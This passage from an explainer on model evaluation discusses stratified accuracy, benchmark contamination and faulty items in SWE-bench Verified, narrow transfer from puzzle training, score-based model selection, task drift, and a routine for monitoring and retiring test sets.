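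**Enumeration.** The evaluator picks seven points, including A and B, and makes every graph that has lines only among those seven:

| Shortest route from A to B | Graphs | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1,048,576 | 100% |
| Two lines | 799,744 | 100% |
| Three or more lines | 171,360 | 0% |
| No route | 77,472 | 100% |

The overall accuracy is 91.8%, lower than the 96.3% that always answering "connected" would score. The failure follows a regular pattern, which is obvious from the accuracy within each stratum but not from the overall figure.

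**A second generator.** A colleague writes a program that places 20 lines at random and finds the shortest route by searching. It runs until it has 1,000 graphs for each route length from one to five and 5,000 unconnected graphs. The model gets 70% right, missing all 3,000 graphs with routes of three or more lines. To complete the cross-generator table, the evaluator trains a new copy of the network on the second generator's output. If the new copy scores 97% on that generator and 95% on the first, the long routes are not too hard for the network to learn.

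The second generator also fails to expose some of the model's errors. All its graphs have 20 lines, so the model makes no false positives on them. The strata showed only 42 false positives among 5,000 unconnected graphs, and the edits were needed to show that adding lines produces many more.

**Real items.** The model is meant to check whether two machines in a small office network can reach each other, and the evaluator has records of 200 such networks. For a two-sample test, the evaluator trains a classifier on half of these networks and an equal number of generated graphs. It classifies 92% of the held-out items correctly as real or generated, far above the test's 55.8% cut-off. All the office networks have 20 to 26 lines, but few of the generated graphs do.

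A search can label the office networks immediately, so the evaluator also runs the model on all 200. The model gets 149 right. The 51 it gets wrong are all connected pairs whose shortest route has three or more lines.

There was only one training generator, so the evaluator had none to hold out. They could publish this sentence:

On 200 office networks, the model classified 74.5% of machine pairs correctly (95% interval: 68% to 80%) and missed all 51 connections that needed three or more links. It scored 99.5% on graphs from its training generator, but counting lines alone scores 99.2% on those graphs, so its accuracy there is not evidence that it can find connections that long.

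## How a test set stops representing the task over time

The 74.5% in that audit describes one model on 200 office networks at one time. If developers later train on those networks, or the office doubles the machines it uses, the next model's score on the same test could be misleading. Benchmarks, the published tests many developers use to compare models, are especially likely to go out of date this way.

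### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software. Each of its 500 problems comes from an issue that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. Hidden tests taken from the programmers' fix check that change.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the test became less useful. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older version, with three engineers on each problem, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. The scores were a good guide to progress for a while, but in the six months before February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

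Scores can level off because models have stopped improving or because nobody could solve the remaining items fairly. To find out which, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that at least 59.4% had faults that could make a correct solution fail:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
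- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug, while its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The audit covered only 138 hard problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362. *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research group Epoch AI publishes its own results on the test, had earlier put the error rate at 5–10% but now labels the test "Flawed".

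Faults like these matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of a test's items are faulty and every model fails them:

| Sound items the model gets wrong | Score | Share of its errors caused by faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57.0% | 12% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 2% | 93.1% | 72% |
| None | 95.0% | 100% |

In the first row, the faults hardly affect a comparison between models. By the third row, most of the apparent room for improvement comes from faults in the test. The best models would score close together below 100% and fail the same items. The best model on SWE-bench Verified scored 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved, not many more than the 82 with known faults.

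Another sign is an item that a weak model passes more often than a strong one does. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) used this sign to clean a training set by running two models 16 times on each item. The researchers found that such items often had wrong labels, and they suspect the weak model had memorised the wrong answers from its training data.

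### How OpenAI showed prior exposure

The projects behind SWE-bench Verified are public, so their code and fixes can end up in training data. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1.

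OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the human fix for each problem and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. Another model graded the replies, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini reproduced details when given only a problem's ID.

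This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figure.

Later scores make the test even harder to interpret. On 1 September 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the testing company Vals AI, ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0%. The model failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, or some of the problems may have been fairer than the reviewers thought. Opus 5 is probably much better at fixing software than the models of early 2026, but this test can't measure by how much. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

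An evaluator would expect a model trained on published test items to score higher on them than on new items of equal difficulty. A score above the maximum that the test's known faults should allow is also a warning sign, and checking for it doesn't require new items.

### Training on a puzzle generator

If a developer has trained a model on puzzles from a generator, new puzzles from the same generator won't reveal the model's weaknesses on the rest of the problem space. Such training has become common with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each puzzle it solves. A public generator can supply unlimited puzzles for this training.

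*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) measured how far the gains from training in one domain carry over to others. The researchers trained an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5, a small open model, on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each character in these puzzles either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out which ones lie.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
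|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 10.1% | 99.1% | +89.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.3% | 23.3% | +10.0 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 24.4% | 34.0% | +9.6 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 69.0% | 73.2% | +4.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.9% | 74.4% | −8.5 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 31.5% | 17.9% | −13.6 |

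The model gained 89 points on Knights and Knaves puzzles from its own generator and at most ten on any other test. The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three extra problems out of 30. Anyone who judged the model's logical reasoning by Knights and Knaves alone would have seen a huge improvement, but it got worse at Zebra puzzles, which are also logic puzzles.

Even the 99.1% score depended on the same prompt format as in training. With Qwen's usual format, the trained model scored 62.7% on Knights and Knaves and 1.8% on MATH500. Its answers were probably in a form the scoring program couldn't read, since it can't have lost nearly all its mathematical ability.

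Other studies found broader benefits. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on their own algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, less than the standard error. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, training on simple if-then logic raised the average score on outside benchmarks by 0.5 points, while training on a richer logic that also had quantifiers such as "every" and "some" raised it by 8.1 points. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on invented facts improved answers to questions that combine several real ones. The invented facts didn't overlap with the real ones, so memorised facts can't explain the gain.

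Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, found the largest gain on hard mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of puzzle and no mathematics problems. The share of very hard competition problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Of those 20 points, seven came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated another model's puzzle solutions, six from ordinary reinforcement learning, and seven from a version with a bonus for unusual correct solutions. The bonus helped much less when the model had only one attempt.

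How well training transfers also depends on the kind of task. In the cross-domain study that flagged wrong labels, training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, coding and science, but performance on logic puzzles improved mainly from training on logic puzzles. The researchers think this is because the models had already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science before reinforcement learning. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on a narrow set of visual tasks could make a model worse at others by teaching it a default strategy that was wrong for them.

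Practice on puzzles can improve reasoning on other tasks, but the gain on the training generator is a poor predictor of the gain elsewhere. An evaluator should be suspicious when a score rises sharply on one generator but barely changes on related tests. Similarly, Anthropic's training on test-like scenarios improved the test result but not the audit results.

### Choosing models by their scores

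A test can lose value even if no model trains on it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tries them all on the same 500 items. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 83.3% on average, by luck. On new items, it will score about 80%.

The cross-domain study chose models this way, testing each one on 13 tasks every ten training steps and keeping the version with the best average. Versions from one training run tend to make the same mistakes, so the bias is probably smaller than in the example.

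When this problem occurs, the chosen model's score drops more on new items than the scores of the versions the developer rejected. Rebuilt image test sets gave little evidence of this, so evaluators shouldn't assume that every popular test is badly affected. A University of Sydney article (2026) argued that rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, only meant that models had got better at that kind of question, because the benchmark had become a target. That may be right, but rising scores alone can't establish it, because models that had improved in general would also score higher.

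### When the task changes

A test set can stop representing a task when the work changes, even if its items stay secret and correct. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sampled the human fixes in SWE-bench Verified and found that they changed about 17 lines of code on average. The changes in METR's previous study averaged over 500 lines. If programmers start giving models jobs of that size, even a perfect score on the smaller fixes would measure performance on only a small part of the work.

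Programmers also want more from a change than passing tests. METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of them. The benchmark's faulty items also reject good solutions, so it makes errors in both directions.

Retesting a model that hasn't been updated can help detect a change in the task. If the model does as well as before on the old items but worse on new ones from current use, the task has probably become harder or different. The evaluator has to keep the testing software the same, because changing it can also change scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools models use to run commands and edit files, as well as the limits on how much text they could process. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly, so Epoch AI retested key models and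 now shows only the newer results by default.

### Repeated tries and close variants

Stricter scoring can make a nearly saturated test informative again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

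The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on a whole family across repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a measure that allowed failed tries.

Testing a model once on each question doesn't show whether it fails at random or always on the same questions. Suppose one model has a 3% chance of getting any question wrong, and another always fails the same 3% of questions. Both score 97% with one try per question. With four tries, the first gets all four right on 88.5% of questions and the second on 97%. But a model that had memorised the answer to one version of a question would be right on every try, so exposing it would take a variation with a different answer.

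The results also suggest that errors cluster. Assuming four tries at each question, a model needs 16 right answers to pass a family. If it got 3% of answers wrong at random, it would pass only 61% of families, far fewer than the best models did. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

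The researchers kept an original question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if such a failure would look absurd. This makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions, so these scores don't estimate accuracy on everyday questions. The filter also lets in some questions that models nearly always get right. If all five models answered a question correctly 99% of the time, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one error in their 20 tries.

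Strict scoring also magnifies the effect of faulty questions. If 1% of the questions had a wrong answer key, nearly 4% of the families would be impossible to pass.

### A monitoring routine

Evaluators can plan for all this when they first publish a test. Google has kept 432 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam private and is asking the public for new ones, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A fuller routine could look like this:

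1. Every three months, collect a new independent test set. If the test is meant to predict performance in use, take the items from current use.
2. Run the newest models on the old and new items, with the same prompts and tools. Also run a *reference model*, an older one with downloadable weights whose training ended before the old items became public.
3. Subtract each model's accuracy on the new items from its accuracy on the old ones.
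4. Have people check the items that the best model failed, old and new, for faults.
5. Count the new items as old from then on. Testing a model through its developer's website sends the items to the developer, even if nobody publishes them.

The reference model helps explain a gap between scores on old and new items. Suppose the newest model scores 95% on old items and 85% on new ones, while the reference model scores 80% and 78%. The new items may be slightly harder, which could account for about two points of the newest model's ten-point drop. The other eight points suggest that the newest model was trained on the old items or their generator's output, or that its developer chose it for its score on the old items. This correction is rough because harder items don't lower every model's score by the same amount.

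Small sets of new items can miss a real drop in accuracy. An evaluator needs about 680 items in each set for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. The extra drop of eight points is less certain because it combines four scores. With 680 items in each set, its 95% interval would run from about 3 to 13 points.

The evaluator should also publish a rule for retiring the test before seeing any results. For example, they could retire it if any of these holds in two rounds running:

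- The newest models drop more than the reference model, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.
- More than half of the old items that the best model fails turn out to be faulty.
- The reference model scores at least five points lower on new items from current use than on old ones, and the 95% interval for that drop excludes zero.

Without such a rule, developers can keep reporting scores on a test while their models lead and find faults in the test when their models fall behind. OpenAI gave good reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified, but it was also deciding which scores to report for its own models.

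A replacement test set needs an audit before anyone relies on it. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro because it had found fewer signs that models had already seen its problems. The news site NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of the test's 731 public problems.
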